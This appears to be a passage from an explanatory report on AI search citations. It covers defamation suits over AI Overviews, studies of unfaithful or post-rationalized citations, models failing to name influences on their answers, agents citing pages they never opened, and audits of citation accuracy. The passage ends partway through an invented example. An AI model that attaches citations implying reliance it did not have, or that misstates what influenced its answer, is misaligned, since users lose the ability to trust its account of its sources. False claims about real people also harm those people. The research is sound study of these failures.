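In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed part of Keene's defamation suit to proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not responded as of the next day.

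A similar case in Canada ended without a ruling. Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 over an AI Overview. He said it had falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. He sought $1.5 million but discontinued the suit on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026).

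A false record like this can come from a page about someone with the same name, or the model can make it up, and the wording of the summary doesn't show which happened. The cause affects how the error can be corrected, because a page about a namesake may be accurate, in which case its publisher has nothing to fix.

### Google's response in Germany

A Munich court has gone further than the courts in these North American cases. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court held Google liable for the false claims, and Google said on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, according to *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026). The magazine Security Management reports that the court also granted a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the claims. The court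 decided that text generated by an algorithm does not have the free-speech protection that a person's opinions may have.

A Google spokesperson replied that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that they are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". Both statements could be true without addressing Wolf River's complaint, because the web did contain accurate reports of the Attorney General's lawsuit, but they were about other companies.

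## How do citations get attached after the answer is formed?

A model can write a sentence from memory, or from a different page, and then cite whichever retrieved passage looks like a match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. It makes retrieval substitution harder to trace, because the citation suggests that the sentence came from the cited source, and most readers have no other evidence of where it came from.

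### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on that source when it wrote the sentence. A citation can be either one without the other. In these examples, adapted from Wallat and colleagues, a model correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany.

| Does the source support the sentence? | Did the model rely on the source? | Example |
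|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model reads that Berlin is the capital, answers from that passage and cites it. |
| Yes | No | The model answers from memory and cites the same passage because it agrees. |
| No | Yes | The model uses a passage saying that Bonn is no longer the capital, and cites it. |
| No | No | The model answers from memory and cites a passage on Berlin's nightlife because it mentions Berlin. |

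When the source supports the sentence, the reader sees the same answer and the same citation whether or not the model used the source. (In their formal definition, Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it is also correct, so the Bonn citation would not qualify. Here the two properties are kept apart.)

Some systems post-rationalize by design. The model writes an answer without citations, and a separate search then looks for pages that support it. In other systems, the model writes the answer and citations together, with the passages in its input. Those citations may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. A citation's position doesn't show whether it is faithful, because models normally put citations after the words they belong to in either case. To find out whether a passage affected the answer, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

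### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the test had four steps:

1. Give the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and record which passages it cites for each part of its answer.
2. Copy a few words that have a citation, and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them.
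3. Run the model again with the altered passage.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

For example, the model correctly said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. On the second run, the model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

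| Where the researchers planted the words | Second answers that repeated the words | Answers that cited the planted passage for them |
|---|---|---|
| A passage from an unrelated search | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result. The model cited 57% of one kind of planted passage, but this doesn't show that its original citations were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, it kept both original citations. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement on average, so it could easily add another.

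The percentages also exclude the 30–37% of second answers in which the original words did not reappear. Counting those answers as not citing the planted passage would lower the 57% to 39%.

The researchers also checked whether the planted passages contained enough information to answer the question. The model produced the original words in 14–21% of cases when given only the planted passage, compared with 30–43% when given passages it had originally cited. They had expected a figure near zero for the planted passages. Most of these passages probably didn't contain the answer, but the low figure for the original passages suggests that the model's wording was unstable, so this check is fairly weak.

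### A repeat with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not add the planted passage to a list of citations.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited Ledger's Wikipedia article, which says so. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although Ledger's article was still among the passages.

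Some planted passages might attract a citation even without the planted words. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage when they have planted nothing:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In the main version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the search had returned but the model had not cited. The second term must then be zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model repeats its original answer. It does so because the researchers set it to always choose the most likely next token. The table gives the results for four sets of questions.

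| Question set | Passages from | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The rate for RAGTruth is much lower, perhaps because its passages are not from Wikipedia or because its answers are longer. A rate measured on one set of questions doesn't apply to the model in general.

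The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They first counted any citation of that passage, anywhere in the new answer, and got rates of 79–90%. These rates were high because of how they chose the passages, and are not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. The answer already cited every chosen passage, so the rate without planted words was 100%, and subtracting this control gives a negative number. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was 10.6–19.7%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

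This artefact doesn't explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for passages of the same kind, because they counted only citations for the copied words. The two studies differ in the model, the number of citations allowed and the answers left out, so we can't tell which difference accounts for the gap between 57% and 14%.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. Their test supports a narrower claim, that four copied words can redirect about that many citations in one model with 7 billion parameters. The true share of unfaithful citations could be higher, because an unfaithful citation may not move, for instance when the model answers from memory and keeps citing the passage that best agrees with its answer. The share could also be lower, because a citation that moves may have been faithful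 the first time.

A moved citation may not be a sign of post-rationalization. The planted passage contains the copied words, and the researchers had told the model to answer only from the passages. If a text about the Joker ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", the model might treat those words as a cut-off statement of the answer. Citing that text would still be a bad choice when Ledger's own article is available, but it would not mean that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it occurs. They also planted the words at the end of the passage every time, so the position may have affected the citations.

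Features other than wording can also influence which passage a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled each passage as written by a human or by an AI. When the passage with the answer had the human label and the others had the AI label, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations were correct. Swapping the labels without changing the passages reduced this to 44.8%. Mistral and GPT-4 showed the same preference for the human label, though all three models are now old.

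### Training on correct answers

Developers train some search agents with reinforcement learning, usually rewarding the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations, using three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model.

In eleven of twelve comparisons, the agent's rate did not differ significantly from the original model's. In the twelfth, R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%. No gain would be expected if the reward ignores citations, since the agent is then not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

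The study would probably have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so training could have halved the rate there undetected. The RAGTruth results are more precise and are consistent with an improvement of at most 0.7 points.

The test also gave the agents five fixed passages and required them to answer at once, although they had learned to search several times. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the citation comparison did not cover quite the same questions for both models.

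### Removing passages

Instead of planting words, researchers can remove text and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *ContextCite*. They measure the effect of removing a piece of text as a drop in log-probability:

drop = log P(answer | question, all the text) − log P(answer | question, the text without that piece)

In the invented kettle example from earlier, a model might say the Kelmo 3 has a two-year warranty because a page gives that figure for the Kelmo 2. Suppose the probability of this answer is 0.60 with all the text and 0.03 without the sentence about the Kelmo 2's warranty. Removing that sentence lowers the log probability by log(0.60 / 0.03), or about 3.0. Removing a sentence about the kettle's colour might lower the probability only to 0.58, a drop of about 0.03 in log probability, so the model evidently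 relied on the warranty sentence.

Testing every sentence separately would take one run per sentence. ContextCite instead removes random sets of sentences, with each sentence having an even chance of staying in, and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits an equation that predicts this probability from which sentences were present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

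Here p is the probability of the original answer, and each v is 1 if its sentence was present and 0 if not. Each weight w is a sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish this from an entailment check, which looks for a source that supports the answer. If the model misreads a passage, there may be no supporting source, but ContextCite can still identify the passage it misread. They tested it on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The method needs the model's probabilities, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't see.

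Scoring passages by removing them also works poorly when the model already knows the answer. Removing a passage then changes little, so even one that fully supports the answer can score near zero. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with a mixture of passages from that collection and passages they had not seen. Scores from ContextCite and three similar methods distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well as random guessing. The methods' rankings of the passages also changed considerably once a model had learned the documents.

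Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure, which is right if a system uses the scores to decide which evidence to show a reader. But if the scores are meant to measure whether the answer depended on the passage, a score near zero may be correct. It can't distinguish a model that ignored the passage from one that used it to confirm an answer it already remembered. This ambiguity should be less of a problem for recent news or obscure facts, about which the model remembers little.

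### Looking inside the network

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal process that leads a model to cite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a short document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and once with a sentence of the same structure about something else. At the end of the answer, they measured how much more likely the model was to open a citation than to end the sentence.

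They then used activation patching, which copies the internal state of one part of the network from one run into the other. The effect of each patch is:

score = (preference after the patch − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means the patch made the model as ready to cite as if it had received the relevant document, and a score of 0 means the patch had no effect.

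Citing depended on many parts of the network and was easier to disrupt than to trigger. An important early signal came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but the network's state at that word depended on whether the document had already mentioned Uganda. The state at "Kampala", the answer, was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that name matching may determine whether the model cites, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

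Further tests support the map of the network, at least for simple questions. Strengthening the parts that promote citing restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out. Weakening the parts that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

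The evidence that citing and answering are separate is weaker, because the researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer. The design also favoured finding that the model matches names, since the two documents differed mainly in subject. Patching therefore could not have shown whether the model also compares dates or scope. If models rely on matching names, they could cite a company's 2023 report for a question about 2024 as easily as the right report.

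### Training models to name their influences

In *Did the Model Use That?*, published in October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues train a model to say what its answer depended on. They ask the model to end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and then names any outside information it needed or says "none". To determine the correct line, they ask the model the same question four more times without the information. They count the information as influential if the model gives the answer that the information supports when it is present, but gives that answer in at most one of the four runs without it. They then replace the model's closing line with the correct one and train the model on the result.

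A model can fail to name information that changed its answer (an omission) or name information that made no difference (a false attribution). The table shows the rate of each error for Qwen3-8B.

| Information supplied | Training | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suggested answer | Before | 100% | 1% |
| A user's suggested answer | After | 14% | 14% |
| A passage arguing for a wrong answer | Before | 2% | 65% |
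| A passage arguing for a wrong answer | After, in three training runs | 8–14% | 21–38% |

Before training, the model never credited a user's suggestion that had changed its answer, but it credited passages almost regardless of whether they had affected the answer. The results for passages are more relevant to unfaithful citations. They improved clearly after training, but the trained model still credited at least a fifth of the passages that had made no difference.

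Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven leading commercial models without this training. When prompts included user suggestions, most of these models erred mainly by failing to name suggestions that had changed their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named such suggestions in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 named them in 55%, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

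The training has to cover the kind of information the model will encounter. A version trained only on user suggestions named 15% of the passages that had changed its answer. Training the model to mention an influence in its written reasoning also left its closing line no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues still consider rerunning the model without the information the more reliable test, and training a substitute that needs less computation. One extra run almost always gave the same label as the four they used. They warn that readers may take the label "none" as proof that the model used only its own knowledge. The labels also depend on whether the answer changed, so information that only reinforced an answer counts as having no influence.

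### A faithful citation to the wrong source

These methods could also clarify some errors that look like retrieval substitution. When GPT-5 said that Indians make up ten percent of working merchant mariners and cited Sagar Sandesh, it may have taken the figure from that site, or it may have remembered the figure and cited the site because it gave the same one. Suzgun and colleagues plausibly assume that the model answered from the English sources it found, but the published reply would look the same either way. Running the question again without those sources would help distinguish the two explanations.

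A faithful citation can still point to an unsuitable source. In the kettle example, removing the sentence about the Kelmo 2 makes the answer much less likely, so a citation to that page accurately shows where the two-year figure came from, but the user still has the warranty for a different kettle. A model can also remember the correct warranty and cite the Kelmo 3 manual without having used it, which is post-rationalization but not retrieval substitution. The rates in these studies therefore concern whether a citation shows where an answer came from, and they can't be used to estimate how often models answer from a neighbouring source.

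## What do citation audits of AI search engines show, and what do they miss?

A citation audit collects answers from public AI search tools and checks whether the cited pages support them. It measures citation correctness but not whether the model relied on those pages. Failure rates in the main audits since 2023 range from 11% to more than 60%, largely because the auditors counted different things.

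### Sentences and citations

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four paid annotators compared the answers with the cited pages, and the researchers calculated two scores:

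citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

If two of an answer's four sentences have no citation and the other two have one good citation each, the answer has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%. Across the engines, recall averaged 51.5% and precision averaged 74.5%. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

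| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The engine with the most precise citations got the lowest helpfulness rating, and the one with the least precise got the highest. The correlation between precision and helpfulness is −0.96, although it comes from only four averages. Liu and colleagues suggest that engines with high precision often copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question.

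One exam question was whether cooperation or competition is the driving force in the evolution of society. An ordinary web search returned pages about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from such pages, which is retrieval substitution. Its citations still scored well on precision because the pages did contain those statements.

### Finding the article and rating the answer

Two later audits concentrated on news. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search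 returned the original article in the first three results.

Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer.

This test comes closer than most to measuring whether a tool has the right source, because every excerpt had a known origin. But the 60% figure combines several faults. Some tools named a different article, some gave a link that did not exist, and Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages. Columbia Journalism Review does not break down these faults across the eight tools.

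Some tools also cited copies. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated versions of Texas Tribune articles for three of the ten excerpts, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks its crawler. A copy has the same text, so it is as good as the original for finding a fact in the article, but it is the wrong source for identifying who published the article, which was the question here.

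Few people ask a chatbot to identify a passage they already have, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may not reflect typical use. They also ran each query only once, so repeating the queries would probably give somewhat different results.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on an audit closer to ordinary use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers generated in May and June 2025.

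They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing issue in 31%. The sourcing category includes claims that the cited page does not support, but also answers with no sources and statements about sources that nobody could check. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing issues would be about 18%.

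The EBU suggests that the wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often credited the broadcaster in its text but linked to another site or gave no link, and 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page.

Some of the cited pages were real but irrelevant. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Its answer referred to only three of them, so it probably didn't base any claim on the mumps article. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, use the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

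In the audit, journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing, so an assistant could easily have reported an earlier count from a genuine article. That would be retrieval substitution, but the journalists did not rate it separately from other errors.

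The journalists worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU cites the results when it calls for regulation. The journalists may therefore have been stricter than an ordinary reader about what counts as a significant issue. But they also knew the news stories well and could notice errors that comparing a sentence with its source would not reveal.

For the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. No one seems to have repeated the international audit in 2026. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, EBU members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

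### Google's AI Overviews on difficult questions

The most widely quoted audit of AI Overviews comes from Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models. Oumi tested the overviews for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. According to the article, which the Miami Herald reprinted, each round covered 4,326 searches. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

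In Oumi's own account, the second pair of figures, 37% and 56%, has a different denominator. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that only 158 queries had usable overviews and citations in both rounds. The percentages are shares of all 158, including those with wrong answers.

| Result for the 158 queries | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
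| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%. With so few queries, the size of the rise is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. A larger sample for Gemini 3 gives a similar share. Of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could assess, 1,472 were correct, and 842 of those (57%) had at least one unsupported claim.

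An overview that gives the right date and cites a page confirming it can still fall short of "fully supported" if it includes a background remark that the page doesn't mention. The figures therefore don't show how often readers would have been unable to confirm the answer to the question itself.

In one wrong answer, Google's overview said that Bob Marley's home in Jamaica had become a museum in 1987, but the Bob Marley Museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to three pages, all about the right museum. A Facebook page belonging to Marley's daughter Cedella had photographs of a visit but no opening date, a travel blog was inexact about the date, and the Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987. The answer seems to have gone wrong because these sources were vague or inconsistent.

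In other cases, the overview misreported a suitable page. Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error in an answer about Goldsboro, North Carolina. The overview misreported a suitable tourism site and gave the Neuse River as the river west of the city, when the correct answer was the Little River.

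### Google's objections and Oumi's interest

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", because some of the reference answers are wrong and the questions don't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own checked version of the test, which has about a quarter of the questions.

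Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, which suggests that faulty reference answers had little effect on the accuracy figures. The comparison doesn't address the complaint about realism, because the checked version draws on the same questions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI selected questions that at least one model had failed, so they should be harder than ordinary searches. Neither objection has much bearing on citations, because whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on how realistic the question is, though a different mix of questions could produce a different rate of unsupported claims.

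Oumi also has a commercial interest in finding a high rate of unsupported claims, because that makes models for detecting them look more necessary, and Webb's article invites readers to build such models on Oumi's platform. The figures may still be right, but Oumi checked the claims with its own model, HallOumi++, which outsiders can't test because it hasn't been released. Oumi's staff compared the model's verdicts with their own on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

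The text given to the checker may matter more. Google's citations often link to a fragment of a page, and in those cases HallOumi++ received only that fragment and the page's title and address. A claim supported only by the next paragraph would therefore count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the page, or sources it did not list.

### AI Overviews for popular searches

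For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026, using terms from Google's list of trending queries in the United States. An overview appeared for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%). The researchers read each cited page in full where they could.

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into single checkable claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited. They obtained verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

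| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported, but in less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% involved a contradiction or conflict. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page said it would only loop around. The other 7.0% had no match in the text the researchers could retrieve. One overview, for instance, said that Coachella festival tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources mentioned.

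Some of those claims may have had support that the researchers could not see. They did not download pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and other social platforms, although Google often cites them. If every failed claim in an overview that cited such a page were supported, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers read them. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category counted as supported, compared with 94.8% in health.

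Missed facts could raise the rate. In a sample of 100 overviews, the model that extracted the claims missed 273 facts, about 17% of those present, and nobody checked whether the missed facts had support. The verdicts were fairly reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 they reviewed.

Xu and colleagues also compared the websites that overviews cite with the rest of Google's first page, using published credibility ratings from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.732, and all first-page results averaged 0.611. But the top three search results scored slightly higher than the cited sites, so the comparison depends on how far down the page a user looks.

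They conclude that source quality and support for claims are largely independent, which would mean that choosing better websites can't solve the problem by itself. They give no figure for this relationship. The correlation they report (0.313, not statistically significant) is between how often overviews appear in a category and how well their claims are supported. Independence is still plausible, because a model can misreport a reputable page as easily as a poor one. Credibility ratings also apply mainly to whole websites, and a highly rated site may have one page about the right year and another about the wrong one.

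The citations varied greatly over time. When the same query produced an overview on two dates, on average only 16% of the pages cited on either date were cited on both. An audit that runs each query once can still give a fair average, but it is a poor guide to what the next person to search will see.

### Why 56% and 11% can both hold

The table brings together the audits' samples, units and results.

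| Audit | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Four engines, 1,450 queries each | Sentences; citations | 51.5% of sentences fully supported; 74.5% of citations supporting |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 2025 | Eight tools, 200 excerpts each | Answers identifying an article | More than 60% incorrect |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Four assistants, 2,709 answers | Answers rated by journalists | 31% with a significant sourcing issue; 45% with any significant issue |
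| Webb (Oumi), 2026 | 158 queries in both rounds | Correct overviews with an unsupported claim, as a share of all 158 | 37%, then 56% |
| Webb (Oumi), 2026 | 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews | Claims | 33% unsupported |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews | Atomic claims | 11.0% unsupported |

Oumi's 56% is a share of overviews, and Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of claims. One unsupported claim is enough to put an entire overview in Oumi's 56%, so a long overview can fail even if most of it is sound. If every claim had the same chance u of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim would be:

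1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims per overview. The overviews that Xu and colleagues studied had about 13 claims each. With u at 11%, the formula gives 78%. The actual share was lower, at 58%, because unsupported claims tended to occur together in the same overviews. Counted by overview, then, the result from Xu and colleagues is close to Oumi's.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because the rates per claim differ widely. Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported, three times the rate in the other study, but its overviews had only about three claims each. Webb describes checking the overviews sentence by sentence, and a sentence often contains several facts. If a sentence had three facts, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, it would contain at least one unsupported fact about 30% of the time. Differences in how the two teams divided the text into claims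 could therefore explain much of the gap.

Their other choices probably contributed too. Oumi compared claims with short fragments and used questions chosen to be difficult, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages and popular searches. The two teams also used different models to check the claims. Nobody appears to have run both methods on the same overviews, so the effect of each choice is unknown.

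For similar reasons, the rise from 51.5% of sentences supported in 2023 to 89% of claims supported in 2026 doesn't measure progress. Liu and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if it had no citation of its own, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, even one cited for a different sentence.

### Supported answers to the wrong question

None of these figures measures how often retrieval substitution happens, because many unsupported claims don't come from a neighbouring source. The overview about Yo-Yo Ma misreported the right page, and some of the weather forecasts were probably correct when Google showed them. A model can also add a fact from its training that none of its sources mentions.

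A substituted answer can pass as supported, as Bing Chat's answer about biological evolution did in 2023. The method Xu and colleagues used would allow some similar errors, but it is stricter in one respect. Their extraction step replaces pronouns with names from the overview, and the checker is told to confirm that each figure belongs to the right entity. This should catch an overview that credits drug X with drug Y's results.

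But the model that extracts the claims receives only the overview, not the search query. Suppose someone searches for the warranty on the invented Kelmo 3 kettle, and the overview is "The warranty lasts two years," with a citation to a page about the Kelmo 2. The extracted claim doesn't name a kettle, and the page mentions a two-year warranty, so the checker could reasonably mark the claim as supported. The checker's instructions include the search query but don't tell it to check whether the cited page answers that query.

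The rate of unsupported answers can't serve as even a rough limit on how often substitution happens. In an invented example, three search engines each give 100 answers, and an audit finds that 11 from each are unsupported.

| Engine | Unsupported answers from a neighbouring source | Supported answers from a neighbouring source | Total substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 |
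| C | 5 | 20 | 25 |

All three engines would have the same published rate, 11%. Reading the 11 unsupported answers by hand would reveal only the substitutions in the first column, but most of engine B's and engine C's substitutions are among the answers that passed.

An audit can find more substitutions if it also checks whether the answer is right or useful. Liu and colleagues' annotators rated helpfulness, which exposed the problem with Bing Chat's answer because it was plainly about the wrong topic. They had no reference answers, so they would have had more trouble noticing a figure from the wrong year.

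Oumi did have reference answers. About 8% of the claims it checked were in overviews that gave a wrong answer, and the cited text supported roughly half of those claims. Some of the supported claims may have been harmless background, and others may have repeated a mistake in the source. But retrieval substitution can also produce a wrong answer that matches its source. Webb doesn't report how many of the wrong answers themselves had support. Sorting the wrong answers by cause, as Suzgun and colleagues did with chatbots' errors about the news, would give a count of substitutions in AI Overviews, though it would miss cases where a neighbouring source happened to give the right answer.

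## What changes when an agent searches many times?

A deep research agent searches many times, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Repeated searching gives it more chances to find the right source. But later searches build on earlier ones, so an agent that picks the wrong company or event at the start can then collect plenty of accurate evidence about it.

### From plan to report

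Many of these systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and input. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe how this works in AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia:

1. A planner outlines the report.
2. Several researchers send queries to a search service, which returns extracts from three pages and a short summary of them.
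3. Each researcher writes notes with citations.
4. An orchestrator turns the notes into a report and edits it.

Agents often don't open the pages they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its cited pages and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists this kind of skimming among the typical errors of search agents, along with stopping too early.

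Ordinary chatbots now search repeatedly too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the chatbots searched, the median number of queries per question ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. The first query took most of its words from the conversation, but later queries increasingly used words from earlier search results and became more specific about dates, places and names.

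Amani and colleagues think this narrowing leads to better results, but they didn't check whether the added names and dates were the right ones. If a query is about the wrong company, making it more specific leads the search further from the right one.

### A report on the wrong company

In this invented example, a user asks for a report on the safety record of Tarrow Freight, a haulage company in Perth, Scotland. Another Tarrow Freight operates in Perth, Australia.

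| Stage | What the agent does | Remaining clue to the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First search | Searches for "Tarrow Freight Perth" and finds the Australian company's website | The page gives an address in Western Australia |
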